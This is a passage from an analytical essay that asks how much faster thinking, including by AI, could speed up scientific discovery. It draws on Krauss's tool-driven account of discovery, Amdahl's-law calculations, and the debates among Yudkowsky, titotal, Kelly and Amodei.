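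Even if the doubling is exact, it measures what scientists write about, not what they discover. Many of the new methods are algorithms and software, which people can design by reasoning once they have a computer. The trend is therefore equally consistent with a growing need for ideas about handling data and a growing dependence on instruments.

### Krauss's causal argument

Krauss argues that new tools cause discoveries, not just that the two go together. In his book he supports this with five arguments, which draw on statistics, evolution, the limits of human cognition, scientific practice and philosophy. The statistical argument compares the periods before and after a tool was invented. Nobody could have seen a cell or a capillary before the microscope, for example. Once it existed, someone was almost bound to see them, and within about sixty years people had seen both.

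Krauss extends this argument to lucky finds. According to *Predictable serendipity* (2026), scientists reported a serendipitous moment in about one in six major discoveries. Krauss argues that luck explains little even in these cases, because the discovery usually came soon after a new tool, and other people with the same tool could have made it. One of his examples is the discharge tube that led Röntgen to X-rays. By contrast, Harwit judged about half of his cosmic phenomena to be unexpected. Astronomy may offer more surprises, but Krauss's figure may also be low because it depends on what scientists reported, and they may not always mention their luck.

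The argument is convincing for capillaries, cells and X-rays, because each discovery consisted largely of noticing something that the instrument made visible. It is less convincing when someone also has to interpret what they see. Comparing the years before and after Leeuwenhoek's lens, for example, would not explain why germ theory took another two centuries.

The before-and-after test gives the same answer for ideas as for tools. Nobody could have found the Higgs boson before there was a powerful enough collider, but physicists would hardly have designed a search for it before someone proposed that it existed. Both were necessary, so the test cannot rank them. The date of a discovery depends on when the last requirement was met. For the Higgs boson, the last requirement was the collider, and for the cosmic microwave background it was the connection between an existing prediction and an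 existing measurement.

Simultaneous discovery is a sign that something had recently become available, but that may be an instrument, a book by Malthus or a theory that everyone in the field has just learned, so it is weak evidence that a tool led to the discovery. Better instruments probably explain why three astronomers measured stellar parallax at about the same time, but natural selection and the Higgs field also had several independent discoverers, who needed no new instrument.

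Lists of great discoveries also omit failures. Krauss can show that every discovery on his list used a method, but not how often a new method leads to a discovery. The detectors that physicists built in the 1980s to look for proton decay, for example, did not find it. Krauss acknowledges part of this problem in *Discovery tools*, where he notes that methods that are never published remain invisible. The lists leave out failed ideas too, including most of the theories of new particles that the LHC has tested. Nobody has counted both the failed instruments and the failed theories, but if theories fail more often than instruments, a theorist's chance of success is lower than the list suggests, and the case for tools is stronger than Krauss's data can show.

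The same omission affects his case against Kuhn. *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts* uses the list of more than 750 discoveries to examine whether science advances by revolutions or by accumulation. In his book Krauss argues for accumulation, because scientists discard many hypotheses and some theories but keep their methods and fields. But a book on the hundred greatest scientists mostly covers work that has lasted, and a survey of accepted discoveries will contain few abandoned theories such as Ptolemy's astronomy.

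Reviews of the book have so far been more favorable than these objections might suggest. A review in *Nature*, quoted on Krauss's page for the book, calls it "paradigm challenging, deeply researched" and applies its argument to AI, which the reviewer thinks would be most useful for designing new scientific tools. Lutz Bornmann, who reviewed the book for *Scientometrics*, is one of Krauss's co-authors on methods papers. The blog post *Serendipity Revisited* (2026) accepts the main finding about luck and criticizes Krauss only for overlooking a closely related study.

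## What the record implies for faster thinking

Averages over hundreds of discoveries don't show how much individual discoveries differ. The table below lists examples from the six earlier cases. Where several enabling dates are defensible, it gives the most plausible one.

| Field | Discovery | Enabling date | Thinking gap | Testing gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planets | Sun-centred system, 1543 | About AD 150 | Nearly 1,400 years | 185 years (shift in starlight) or 295 (parallax) |
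| Planets | Elliptical orbits, 1605 | About 1595 | 10 years | 26 years |
| Germs | Cause of anthrax, 1876 | 1830 | 46 years | None, as Koch's experiments were the test |
| Germs | Viruses, 1898 | 1884 | 14 years | 41 years |
| Relativity | Special theory, 1905 | 1887 | 18 years | 33 years |
| Relativity | General theory, 1915 | 1887 | 28 years | 4 years (eclipse) or 99 (gravitational waves) |
| DNA | Double helix, 1953 | 1952 | 10 months | 5 years |
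| Particles | Higgs field, 1964 | Uncertain | Probably short | 48 years |
| Mathematics | Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | 1859 | 167 years | 1 day |

Outside mathematics, every thinking gap after Copernicus is under 50 years, though the gap for anthrax grows to 200 years if Leeuwenhoek's lens was good enough. The testing gaps show no such decline. Two of the longest, for gravitational waves and the Higgs boson, ended in the 2010s.

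If scientists have an idea sooner, they may only have to wait longer to confirm it. If Beijerinck had argued for a virus as early as 1884, the first pictures of one would still have come in 1939. Faster thinking leads to earlier confirmation only when people already have the means to test the idea, as they did for general relativity and the Riemann hypothesis.

Famous discoveries are not a random sample, so an average of these rows would not represent discoveries in general. The rows do show that the effect of faster thinking depends on how much of each delay was spent thinking, and a calculation can make that precise.

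### A worked example

Discoveries build on one another, so small savings can add up along a chain of them, just as delays can.

Suppose a field goes through five rounds. In each, people spend 20 years building a new tool and 6 years working out what it lets them discover. The 6 years is Krauss's average lag for the most recent discoveries. The 20 years is an assumption, because nobody has measured how long tool-building usually takes. The five rounds take

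5 × (20 + 6) = 130 years.

If people think ten times faster and the tools come no sooner, they take

5 × (20 + 0.6) = 103 years.

Science has then gone 1.26 times faster. Instant thinking would still leave 100 years of tool-building, so the speed-up could never exceed 1.3.

Engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *k* times faster, the whole process becomes

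1 / (1 − f + f/k)

times faster. In the example *f* is 6/26, or 23 per cent. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains the point with a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which are travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, so the shopper finishes 2.5 times sooner, not ten.

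But building a tool also takes thought. Someone has to come up with the design, find out why the first version fails and choose what to try next. Suppose half of the 20 years is design thinking of this kind, which is another assumption. Thinking ten times faster then gives

5 × (10 + 1 + 0.6) = 58 years,

a speed-up of 2.2.

A longer lag after each tool has a similar effect. Krauss's average lag for the 1800s was 30 years. At that lag, if building the tools involves no thinking, five rounds take 250 years at ordinary speed and 115 at ten times the speed, again a speed-up of 2.2. By this estimate, faster thinking would have helped nineteenth-century science considerably more than it would help science now.

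The next table shows how the speed-up changes with the two assumptions when the lag stays at six years and people think ten times faster.

| Tool-building per round | No design thinking | A quarter | Half | Three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 20 years | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 40 years | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

The share of design thinking affects the speed-up most. With tool-building held at 20 years, raising the share from zero to three-quarters nearly triples the speed-up. With the share held at half, lengthening tool-building from 10 years to 40 only lowers the speed-up from 2.6 to 2.0. Increasing the speed of thought soon adds little. Thinking a thousand times faster instead of ten times faster raises a speed-up of 1.26 to 1.30, and one of 2.2 to 2.6.

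There is little evidence about what share of a delay is spent thinking, and the share clearly varies. Of the 48 years between the prediction of the Higgs boson and its discovery, 18 went into building the Large Hadron Collider, repairing it and collecting data. The other 30 included developing magnets and winning approval, but even if they had all been spent thinking, people who thought ten times faster would still have taken 21 years to find the particle, a speed-up of 2.3. At the other extreme, the parts for X-ray diffraction were on sale years before Laue thought of combining them, so nearly all of that delay could count as thinking. Half is only a guess, though a reasonable one between such cases.

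### Errors in both directions

The estimate could be too high because scientists spend some of the years after a new tool arrives raising money, running experiments and trying to persuade colleagues, rather than thinking. Darwin had to wait for his pigeons to breed, and surgeons ignored Davy's suggestion about nitrous oxide for more than forty years. If half of each six-year lag is work of this sort, the speed-up of 1.26 falls to 1.12, and the speed-up of 2.2 falls to 1.8.

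It could also be too low, because a better thinker might do more than reach the same conclusions in less time. It might, for example, get more out of existing data. *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a 2025 test at Imperial College London. Researchers there had spent years on experiments to learn how bacteria of different species exchange DNA. They gave the question to Google's "co-scientist", a group of AI agents that propose and criticise hypotheses, without showing it their unpublished results. In about two days it reached essentially the same explanation from published work. The microbiologist Tiago Costa compared this to starting a 100-metre race at the 30-metre mark.

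Taken literally, Costa's comparison means a speed-up of about 1.4, close to the low figure in the worked example. The system took two days instead of years, but Costa put the saving at only 30 per cent, presumably because somebody would still have had to do experiments to check the answer. This was also a single case, in which the researchers knew the answer beforehand.

Such work is still uneven, as another example in the same report shows. A Stanford geneticist gave an AI system called Kosmos a table with 30 million rows. It overlooked a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region, and found a previously unnoticed feature of cancer cells only after she corrected it.

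Better thinkers might also choose better experiments. The Italian collider Adone, for example, could have found the J/psi several years sooner if physicists had guessed its mass. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that an intelligent AI would learn more from each experiment and run more of them side by side. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down* adds that it could replace some experiments with simulations, provided the simulations do not require unknown physics or too much computing.

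That proviso excludes many questions, including the mass of the Higgs boson, which nobody could have simulated because the theory leaves it open. Simulations are more useful in chemistry, where people know the underlying physics. *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"* (2026), written by someone who develops chemistry simulations for a living and admits the bias, recommends them as a quick check on an AI's reasoning before anyone pays for laboratory work. For instance, a program can show that a molecule is too big for a protein's pocket. But it is poor at predicting how tightly a molecule that fits will bind, so chemists still have to measure that.

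Finally, people may have missed whole routes to discoveries, and a list of past discoveries could not show them. 张 gives a possible example. Dewpoint Therapeutics wanted to break up certain droplets of protein and other molecules inside cells. The co-scientist proposed sticking the droplets together instead, which might stop the cell from reading a gene called *MYC*. The researchers found the idea attractive, but it is not yet a treatment.

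So far AI may be making science less adventurous. 虎嗅网's *AI for Science最难学会的，是换一个问题* (2026) reports a study in *Nature* of 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI tools published more and were cited more, but as scientists adopted these tools, the range of topics they collectively studied shrank by 4.63 per cent and interaction between them fell by 22 per cent. This suggests that faster thinking won't automatically lead scientists to try new approaches. It doesn't show that faster thinking must narrow research, because the study's data come from people choosing how to use AI, often where data were already plentiful.

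### How much a thinker could learn from old data

Yudkowsky, best known for warning about AI far more capable than any human, thinks people extract only a tiny part of the information in their data. If he is right, many of the enabling dates in the first table are too late, because a good enough thinker could have made the discoveries with less data.

Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Speed* (2008) uses general relativity to argue this. Apart from Mercury's orbit, Einstein had almost no measurements that contradicted Newton's theory of gravity. Yudkowsky says Einstein succeeded by studying what the other laws of physics had in common and asking what a law of gravity with the same pattern would look like. This ruled out most of the possible equations before anyone had tested them.

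Yudkowsky then imagines a history in which physicists keep the ether. They add one correction for Mercury's orbit, another for the bending of light around stars and another for clocks that run fast in aeroplanes. Eventually someone combines the corrections into Einstein's equations, and everyone agrees that nobody could have found the equations without all those measurements. The story is a good warning about enabling dates, because historians can see which data a discoverer used, but it is much harder to tell which data a better thinker could have done without.

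The original post said that Einstein reasoned for years without making a mistake that he needed more evidence to correct. In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that Einstein had spent 1913 to 1915 on a wrong theory, and that its poor prediction for Mercury was one of the main reasons he gave it up. Yudkowsky accepted the correction, which weakens the example because Einstein needed the evidence from Mercury during the work as well as after it. But astronomers had measured Mercury's drift decades earlier, so the case still supports the idea of a long gap between having the evidence and working out the theory. Yudkowsky also warns that people remember those whose bold reasoning turned out to be right. A commenter asked what share of those who reasoned this way had succeeded, which nobody seems to know.

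A day later he made a much stronger claim in *That Alien Message* (2008). The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and Einsteins are common. Stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second for about six weeks. After years of work, people conclude that the 4.2 million bits form a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. A second picture arrives ten years later and a third ten years after that. By the fifth, people understand the physics of the senders' world well enough to predict nearly everything in it, although only moments have passed for the senders.

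Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might not consider the theory likelier than Newton's. He bases this on the theoretical limit that one bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. Human scientists are nowhere near that limit, but a reasoner that reached it, starting with every theory a computer could run and favouring the simpler ones, could in principle narrow them down extremely fast.

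A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that a few frames might show that the world has three dimensions and that the apple accelerates steadily. More frames of the same apple would add very little, because they repeat what the earlier ones showed. The limit of one halving per bit applies only to bits that give the viewer new information.

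The apple also gives a misleading impression of gravity. In Newton's theory, all masses attract one another, but two apples falling side by side go straight down and do not visibly approach each other. To reconcile the two, a viewer would have to suppose that there is an unseen object some 10²⁵ times heavier than an apple. A simpler theory is that everything accelerates downward. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but in ten seconds each would move only about a nanometre, and a light breeze pushes on them several billion times harder than they pull on each other. (titotal's figure for the movement is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip, which does not affect the argument.) Henry Cavendish needed 160-kilogram balls and a delicate balance shielded from draughts to measure this kind of attraction in the eighteenth century.

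Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. Near the earth's surface, their predictions differ by less than one part in a billion. Over a one-metre fall, that is less than a nanometre, which no webcam could detect.

Commenters defended Yudkowsky on simplicity. One observed that both theories predict almost the same force between everyday objects, so the apple is no evidence for Newton over Einstein. General relativity might even be the simpler theory to a mind that found its mathematics easy. Another argued that apples and grass could not exist in a purely Newtonian world, because chemistry depends on quantum physics, so a superintelligence could work backward from their existence to the laws that allow them. titotal replied that the pictures in the post were made with two graphics programs, neither of which contained Newton's or Einstein's law of gravity. A viewer would need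 to know that an apple was real before inferring the laws of nature from it.

titotal is right about what the frames can show, and Yudkowsky's claim survives only because it is weaker than it sounds. A mind with unlimited computing power might well list general relativity among its hypotheses, along with a vast number of others that fit three frames equally well. In that case it would have no thinking gap but would still have the whole testing gap. Physicists who had to choose between Einstein's and Nordström's theories were in a milder version of this position.

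Real programs have had more modest results. Cosmos Institute's *Science Needs Scientists* describes software, presented in a 1987 book, that rediscovered many laws of physics and chemistry by searching through possible formulas. It couldn't handle larger problems because the number of possibilities grew too fast. When a later program found laws of motion in recordings of moving objects, some of Yudkowsky's readers took it as support for his claim. He disagreed in *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, calling the result "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". The researchers had told the program to look for quantities that stay constant, and had picked a situation where that advice would work.

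### Experiments that take calendar time

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, thinks people who expect superintelligence to transform the world quickly confuse intelligence with work. In his Technium essay *Thinkism*, he quotes a scenario in which a new AI works out within hours how artificial proteins fold, then orders some from laboratories by email. Two days later it has tiny machines that can build better ones. Kelly calls the belief that thinking alone can solve such problems *thinkism*.

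Kelly objects that nobody can learn how cells age by reading everything biologists have written, because the necessary experiments have not been done. Cells grow at their own pace, so these experiments take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. People can speed up a simulation, but they have to check it against a real process that runs at ordinary speed. He accepts that AI will accelerate science, but not that it will do so overnight.

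The long gaps between ideas and their tests support Kelly's argument, as does the two-year wait for enough collisions to reveal the Higgs boson. But he underestimates what people can learn from existing data, such as the protein structures used to train AlphaFold and the sequences that Mojica searched to explain CRISPR. His argument holds when nobody has made the decisive measurement, but faster thinking can help when someone has made it without seeing what it means.

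### Ten times as many discoveries

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, tries to find a position between Kelly's and the overnight transformation that Kelly was mocking. Borrowing from economics, he argues that extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short, just as more pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes. The limits he lists are the speed of the physical world, missing data, unpredictable systems, human rules and the laws of physics. He agrees with Kelly about particle physics, where he doubts that superintelligent theorists would do much better except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

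Amodei is far more optimistic about biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a technique for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks "powerful AI" could make such discoveries at ten times the present rate, which would give biologists 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He defines powerful AI as millions of copies of a system that is smarter than most Nobel prizewinners and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

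He gives several reasons. The same few people often make more than one of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the projects were small and had little support, so money was not the main obstacle. The discoveries also often "could have been made" years earlier. His example is CRISPR. He says biologists had known since the 1980s that it was part of the immune system of bacteria, but it took another 25 years for anyone to turn it into a method of editing genes.

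The history of CRISPR supports this less well than he suggests. In the 1980s biologists knew only that the repeats existed. Mojica could connect them with immunity in 2005 only because others had sequenced enough viruses by then. Biologists then needed further experiments to turn CRISPR into a tool. The delay due to thinking was therefore probably a few years, not 25. PCR is a better example, with a delay of about six years, or 13 on a generous count.

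Amodei also mentions mRNA vaccines, which were delayed because funders and other scientists took a long time to persuade. An inventor who thought faster would still have had to persuade them, unless the funders and scientists thought faster too.

By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if thinking takes up at least 90 per cent of the time, and nothing in the record of biology suggests a share that high. However, Amodei predicts how many discoveries people will make each year, not how long each will take. He believes many of them are independent, so AI could work on a hundred at once. The five rounds in the worked example have to happen in order, so running many such sequences in parallel would produce more discoveries but wouldn't make any one sequence finish sooner. His prediction is also more plausible if rounds in biology are shorter than 26 years, which seems likely for cheap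 techniques such as PCR.

He accepts that the need to do things in order and to wait still limits the rate of progress. He gives this as the reason the rate should not rise a hundredfold: experiments and new equipment take a certain time, and people have to repeat them a certain number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, but open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. The larger figure is hard to reconcile with his argument, since it means at least 100 years of progress per year.

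A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that in Amodei's scenario AI stops improving for five to ten years at a level slightly above the best humans. Amodei does say in a footnote that AI will probably help to build better AI, but he expects this to matter less than people imagine, again because extra intelligence brings smaller and smaller gains. The worked example supports Amodei on speed, since thinking a thousand times faster achieves little more than thinking ten times faster. It doesn't settle the more important question of whether a much better thinker would need fewer experiments.

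Asimov Press' *AI for Science* questions whether biologists have the data to make discoveries by reading published papers. The papers contain errors and misleading results, they mostly leave out failed experiments, and many are behind paywalls. AI might help find the errors, but it cannot recover results that nobody recorded.

By late 2026 there was some evidence about what happens when ideas become easier to produce. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Forty-one per cent said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who saved time by using AI, 89 per cent spent more than a tenth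 of the saved time checking its output, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter.

This is what Amdahl's law predicts when only the early stages of research get faster. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI, so the percentages may not hold for scientists in general. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman gives an illustration in which reading the literature and thinking of hypotheses take up 5 per cent of a project, so doing them a hundred times faster shortens it by less than 5 per cent. That figure is much lower than the 23 per cent in the worked example, but it leaves out the thinking scientists do while designing experiments and interpreting results.

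Materials science has the largest backlog. 新华社's *从“工具”到“搭档” AI应怎样助力科研* (2026) reports that a DeepMind AI tool predicted 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable, and that experimenters have confirmed fewer than 0.2 per cent of the predictions. Most stable crystals have no obvious use, so the low figure does not mean that chemists are missing hundreds of thousands of useful materials. They would gain more from an AI that could identify the few worth making. Google DeepMind's own *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

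Automation could shorten the experiments themselves, but so far only some of them. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories mostly handle some kinds of chemistry, that they can be prohibitively expensive, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Ross King, a computational biologist at Cambridge, compares an experimental plan written by AI to a soufflé recipe given to an inexperienced cook. The plan may include every step, but someone still has to know what to do when the experiment goes wrong.

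### Using AI to design instruments

If the share of tool-building that consists of thinking matters most, the best use of a fast thinker may be to design tools. Evans made this case in "Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools", a review of Krauss's book in *Nature* in August 2026. In the passage Krauss quotes, Evans sees the book as a guide to a more fruitful direction for AI in science, because "to think differently, we must first build the tools to see differently."

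A designer might start with a table that Krauss describes in an abstract, which arranges the methods and tools of science to reveal combinations that few people or none have tried. Krauss asks how many breakthroughs people are missing because they wait for new tools to appear by chance. The table could be useful, but finding an untried combination is easier than finding one worth trying, just as predicting a crystal is easier than knowing whether anyone needs it.

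Others describe AI itself as the new instrument. Kohli, in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, calls it a lens for understanding nature and cites AlphaFold as an example. By the definitions used here, AlphaFold shortened the thinking but was not a tool, because it made no new observations and others still had to do the measuring. A microscope designed by AI would count as a tool.

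The gain that Evans expects has precedents. Lister's rule for spacing lenses improved the microscope without any new material, and van der Meer's method of gathering antiprotons let CERN find the W and Z particles with an accelerator it already had.

Faster thinking helps less when most of the time goes into construction, though good design can shorten construction too. If someone worked out how to make magnets twice as strong, CERN could reach the energy planned for its 91-kilometre ring with a ring about half as long. Computers could help to choose the superconductor and the shape of the coils. But engineers would still have to make the wire, test whether it survives the forces inside a magnet, and manufacture thousands of magnets before the collider could run.
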